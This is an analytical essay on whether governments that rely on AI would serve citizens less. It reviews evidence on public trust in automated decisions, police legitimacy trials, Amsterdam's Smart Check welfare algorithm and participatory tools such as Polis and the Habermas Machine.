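A few years of improvement would not refute the argument, because it allows for gains before a decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise at first, because AI makes people more productive, and collapse only as automation nears completion. In the toy model, k might rise from 20 to 30, and the ruler's best spending would more than double to 225 before it fell. Tests of the argument therefore need to be able to show trouble, or its absence, before the decline is complete.

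Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In their view, the curse is taking hold when tax revenues in ordinary economies begin to resemble those of resource states such as Norway or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. That measure would test only the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how complex laws become, how far AI takes over the work of the security forces, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

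Cuts to schools or benefits would be ambiguous evidence, because a government that can't tax AI profits may have run out of money. Clearer evidence would come from a government that grows rich from AI and then ignores what most voters want, restricts their rights or lets their schools decline. The argument would gain support if this happened more often, or sooner, in countries with large AI revenues than in similar democracies without them. Researchers could follow each country before and after its income changed, as Andersen and colleagues did with declining oil producers.

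If governments came to rely on AI for most of their revenue and much of their work, and public policy still followed public opinion for a decade or more, that would count against the argument that states serve their citizens less when they need them less. Generous treatment of people who had no job, no property and no prospect of either would also count against it, provided that they could still vote the government out. If governments treated these people well only where they could also riot, the evidence would favour Eibl and Hertog's explanation over the one based on elections.

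## Do people accept the exchange, and is it necessary?

Elected governments that automate their work still have to win votes, so public opinion about being governed this way matters to them. Survey experiments can measure whether people would accept less influence in return for better services, but not whether that exchange is necessary, because a government might be able to deliver some of the gains without reducing people's influence.

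### More trust and less control

Wuttke and colleagues tested whether people accept the exchange with 1,201 people in the UK, recruited from an online panel to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail, each in one of five randomly assigned versions. One version described officials doing the work, and another described AI doing routine tasks and listed the benefits. The other three listed the same benefits but each added one risk: that the government would become unable to manage without AI, that people could not effectively challenge AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how AI reached them.

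Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also strengthened people's sense that they were losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

When the description included a risk, participants' sense of losing control rose to about 5.4. Their trust fell below the level for human officials, even though they had also read about the benefits. Between 66 and 71 per cent of them wanted the state to use less AI.

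No version of the experiment described the faults of human officials. Participants might also have lost trust after reading about caseworkers who lose files and ignore appeals, so the results don't show whether people dislike AI or dislike any government they can't challenge. The experiment also measured feelings about imaginary services, and someone who waits eight months for a real benefit decision may care more about speed than a survey participant does.

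### Results or a say

According to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, people accept a government because they take part in governing (input legitimacy) or because it delivers results (output legitimacy). If people would trade participation for results, they should accept automated decisions that promise better results. Most experiments suggest that they would, but only within limits.

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* reports a study in which 572 people judged different ways of setting the European Union's budget. Participants considered it most democratic for politicians to decide alone. They rated the process and the results about as highly when politicians chose among an algorithm's suggestions as when politicians decided alone. They tended to see decisions by the algorithm alone as illegitimate. They therefore did not expect the algorithm to produce results good enough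 to make up for being less democratic.

British respondents in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI to advise and to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, experts or citizens. They thought AI contributed more to output legitimacy, which comes from good results, than to input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation. They also thought it suited decisions with little ideological content. Distinguishing decisions by their ideological content is sensible, because most people agree on what a correct tax calculation is but disagree about how much tax the rich should pay.

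More human involvement doesn't always make an AI system more acceptable. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, had people in the UK choose between systems for issuing visas and parking permits, all of which combined AI with human staff. People preferred more human involvement in two of three scenarios, but less in the third, where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits. Accuracy, a right of appeal, openness and lower cost all made systems more acceptable, and more human involvement did little to compensate when these were missing.

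Reassuring statements about ethics seem to achieve even less. In a Belgian experiment summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support. People's existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI mattered more.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports that 36.6 per cent of people agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. People can believe this without wanting AI to replace their representatives, just as a patient can think her doctor would choose better than she does and still insist on choosing her own treatment. CIP also found a strong preference for AI that helps people understand issues and make their own decisions.

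### Can people change their minds later?

The benefits of automation often appear before the drawbacks. A permit may immediately take a day instead of a month, while years may pass before somebody needs to appeal and finds that no one can explain the decision. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", in which early gains encourage a government to use more AI and people discover the drawbacks once it depends on the technology. Their experiment fits this account, but it compared different people on the same day and did not track anyone's opinion over the years.

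By the time many people object to an AI system, going back to human staff may take years. An agency that has replaced 294 caseworkers and can train 100 new ones a year would need about three years to restore its staff. Even if voters quickly removed the minister who bought the software, the agency would have to keep using it until then.

Dutch campaigners stopped SyRI, a secret system for finding benefit fraud. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) recounts that the government had used it since 2014 despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State. But SyRI only flagged people to investigate, so the agencies could keep paying benefits without it. It would have been much harder for a court to switch off a system that calculated every payment.

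A government can make its decision to use an AI system easier to reverse by approving the system for two years, requiring a new vote to continue it, and keeping enough trained staff to take the work back. The extra staff would reduce the savings, and a minister under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to let them go early.

### Police need people to call them

Police solve few burglaries or assaults unless somebody reports the crime, describes the offender and agrees to testify. A state that loses people's cooperation may therefore lose some of its ability to control crime. Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after newspapers reported in 2005 that police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. Michael Zoorob later argued that the result depended on an outlier, so the size of the effect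 is in doubt. If people do stop calling, police also record fewer crimes, so official figures can make the city look safer than it is.

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people cooperate with police mainly when they think officers treat them fairly. Researchers call this fair treatment procedural justice. It means that officers let people give their side, apply rules neutrally, show respect and explain what they are doing. In a trial in Brisbane, Australia, officers followed a script based on these principles at random breath tests, and the drivers they stopped thought better of the police. When researchers tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' views got worse.

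A randomized trial in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether fair treatment also reduces crime. David Weisburd, Cody Telep and colleagues assigned 120 crime hot spots to officers with or without five days of training in procedural justice. Crime fell by 14 per cent in the trained officers' hot spots relative to the others, and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Residents of their hot spots were also less likely to say that police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

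The trial is good evidence that police can patrol hot spots more fairly without giving up safety. But it involved only 28 officers, so a few unusually good ones could have affected the result. Residents also did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate, so greater cooperation may not be why crime fell.

### Talking to the people at highest risk

Focused deterrence, like the Chicago police list, starts by identifying people at high risk of violence, but then involves their neighbours. In Boston in the 1990s, police and youth workers identified the gangs behind most shootings and invited members to meetings. Police warned that the next killing would bring police attention to the whole gang. Social workers offered help, and clergy and other residents asked the members to stop. The members therefore learned what the police would do and how to avoid it.

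Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan reviewed 24 evaluations of such programmes and found a moderate average fall in crime. None was a randomized trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. The evaluations also don't show how much the residents contributed. A gang member may stop carrying a gun because a pastor spoke to him, because he got a job, or because he expects to go to prison.

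Problem-oriented policing also seems to work without AI. Police look for the cause of a recurring problem and choose a response to fit it, often with landlords, businesses or residents. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies and estimated a 33.8 per cent reduction in crime and disorder. The nine randomized trials among them found smaller effects. Crime in nearby areas was more likely to fall than to rise.

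One trial in the review nearly separates the effect of the method from the effect of extra police. In Jersey City, two groups of drug hot spots had similar numbers of detectives. In one group the detectives made arrests without a system, while in the other they analysed each drug market and worked with landlords and city agencies.

Hinkle and colleagues found limited effects on people's views of police legitimacy. Involving a landlord in closing a drug house may make a street safer without giving tenants more say over the police.

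The strongest contrary evidence comes from six trials of community policing in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein, Fotini Christia and colleagues surveyed 18,382 citizens and reported in 2021 that more meetings, foot patrols and other contact with residents neither built trust in the police nor reduced crime. Police commanders often moved to other posts, and stations lacked the money or staff to act on what residents told them.

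These trials show that inviting people to talk to the police is not enough to reduce crime. They don't show that participation makes crime worse, or that software would have done better in the same stations. A police force that can't send a car to a reported robbery probably wouldn't send one to a predicted one either.

### A crime map that residents can read

Risk terrain modelling forecasts crime from features of a place. Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy, criminologists at Rutgers University, developed it and published how it works. The software divides a city into small squares and tests which features, such as bars, bus stops or empty buildings, are associated with more crime. It gives each feature a risk value and multiplies the values that apply to a square.

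Suppose a nearby empty building doubles the risk of robbery, a bar multiplies it by 1.5 and a bus stop by 1.2. A square with all three has 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 times the risk of a square with none. Residents can check whether the building is still empty, and ask the city to board it up instead of sending more patrols. Boarding it up might not prevent robberies, because the building may only be a sign of a poor area and not a cause. Still, this gives residents much more to discuss than a forecast based only on past crimes would.

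The developers and their colleagues tested responses based on these maps in several American cities. They reported that gun violence in Newark and car theft in Colorado Springs fell by about a third relative to similar areas. As with PredPol, the testers had an interest in the method. They did not choose the areas at random, and the target areas also got extra police attention. These studies suggest that police can use a readable map to reduce crime, but they don't show that it works better than an ordinary hot spot map.

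### How Amsterdam consulted people about Smart Check

Amsterdam made an unusual effort to build a fair welfare algorithm and to consult the people it would affect. Caseworkers there pass suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began developing the algorithm, Smart Check, to choose which applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

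In late 2021 the developers presented the model to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city. In response to its members, the developers dropped age from the model and reduced the number of variables. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered the use of everybody's data disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, which documents the project.

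The city went ahead anyway. It told its elected councillors about the pilot only in the month when it was due to begin.

Smart Check's developers chose a type of model that people can inspect. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and did not use gender or nationality. Its first version still treated people differently by nationality, according to figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

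| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure, because they were more likely to face a needless investigation, and unfair to Dutch applicants by the second, because a flag against them was more often wrong. The city chose to equalize the first measure so that each group would bear a similar burden. No calculation can settle which measure is right. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, worried that the city had never had a political debate about what it meant by bias.

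The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared in tests. But in the 2023 pilot of nearly 1,600 real applications, the gap reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Women were also 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

Sources disagree about how well the pilot performed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers assessed the same applications separately. The government's algorithm register, overheid.nl, lists only an employee's check of the model's result. Without separate assessments, the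 city would have had no good way to compare the two methods.

One likely fault was simple. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If half the training cases and 7 per cent of real ones deserved investigation, we can correct that score by adjusting the odds:

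real odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

This is a probability of about 9 per cent, although the score would have looked like better than even odds. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council later agreed. Amsterdam had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

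The recipients' advice improved the model but could not stop it, and elected politicians ended the pilot for one of the reasons the recipients had given. There is little sign that consulting them deprived the city of a working system. But ending the pilot returned the work to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

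In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council because, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The document does not mention Smart Check. For the time being, the city would consult organisations that represent recipients, though no regulation would require it to.

Recipients and their supporters also had different priorities from the city. They wanted benefits to keep up with the cost of living and the city to ask for fewer documents. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Early participation could therefore change what a government uses AI for, as well as how fairly the AI works.

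### Voting before the police buy

About two dozen American cities and counties have passed laws that give the public a say before police acquire surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first in 2016. Under a typical law, the police must publish the proposed rules and likely effects, attend a public hearing and get the elected council's approval. They must then report each year on how they used the technology. New York City's 2020 law requires the police to publish their policies but does not let the council veto a purchase.

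These laws can change what police do. Oakland, where an appointed commission of residents reviews proposals, banned predictive policing software in 2021. But a council can approve whatever the police request, and residents who attend hearings may not represent the people the cameras will record.

Voters can also weaken these laws. San Francisco began requiring approval for surveillance technology in 2019, but in 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which lets police try new technology for up to a year before they need an approved policy. The vote was a form of public participation, though it reduced the public's control over later purchases.

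Nobody has established whether approval laws affect crime. The cities that adopted them differ in many ways from those that did not, and their crime rates changed sharply during and after the pandemic. Delaying a useful tool by several months could do real harm, but the weak evidence for predictive policing suggests that cities have often lost little by waiting.

### Using AI to hear more people

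Polis is an open-source program that lets thousands of people discuss a policy without hostile exchanges. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that appeal to every group. It can rank statements by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees.

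Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. One statement is supported by 95 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one, and a second is supported by 70 per cent of each. The first statement would win a simple vote by about 87 per cent to 70. Polis would rank the second higher because it multiplies the groups' levels of support, and 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 is more than 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A small group therefore has more influence than in a majority vote.

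Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, and its government adopted rules that reflected several points of agreement. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's future. Few public meetings attract nearly that many people. But participants are self-selected, and officials can ignore what they say.

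Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups write a common statement. Each person writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the top-ranked draft, and the system revises it. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain and reported the results in 2024. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

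The advantage was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The members did not talk to each other, and the system did not check whether their claims were true. It helped people find wording they could agree on, but a government would still have to decide whether to act on it.

AI may also help people accept decisions they dislike. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects personal experiences and an interactive display shows them beside predicted support for a policy. In a randomized experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions they opposed, using the display increased participants' trust, their understanding of others and their sense that the decision was legitimate. Such a system could help a divided town accept the result of a fair vote. A government could also use it to make people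 feel better about a decision they had no chance to influence.

Abiri would give people a say earlier, through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations on a public "constitution" for AI. Developers would have to use it to train every leading model operating in the country. People could then debate the principles a model should follow, but might still not learn why it refused a particular application. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment, and it assumes that such training works as developers claim.

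Participation that relies on AI can also put people off. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reacted negatively to AI in public deliberation. A council that wants to hear from everyone would do well to keep paper forms and ordinary meetings.

### Which gains survive participation?

Most of the gains that supporters promise don't require a government to exclude its citizens. The table is based on the assumption that the software works, which is still unproven in several of these cases.

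| Gain | Can it survive participation? |
|---|---|
| Less crime in hot spots | Yes, residents can help choose places and responses |
| More consistent decisions | Yes, if people can debate the rules and appeal |
| Fewer bribes | Yes, if bidders and applicants can challenge decisions |
| More tax revenue | Mostly, though some audit criteria must stay secret |
| Lower staff costs | Partly, because hearing people takes staff time |
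| Fewer protests | No |

Reducing bribery requires taking some decisions away from officials, but not from the public. Tax offices have to keep their audit triggers secret, but parliament can still debate whether audits should focus on rich or poor taxpayers.

An agency can let people appeal automated decisions and still keep most of its savings on staff. If 5 per cent of people appeal against a million decisions and each appeal takes an hour, the agency needs about 29 full-time staff to hear them, a tenth of the 294 needed to decide every case by hand. The cost rises quickly if the software makes many mistakes, which gives the agency a reason to improve it. But when an agency saves money by making appeals too difficult, as happened under Robodebt, the savings depend on excluding people.

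Preventing protest benefits rulers more than citizens, and it is incompatible with public participation because protest is a way of participating. A city that lets residents decide whether cameras may identify demonstrators has to accept that more people may then demonstrate.
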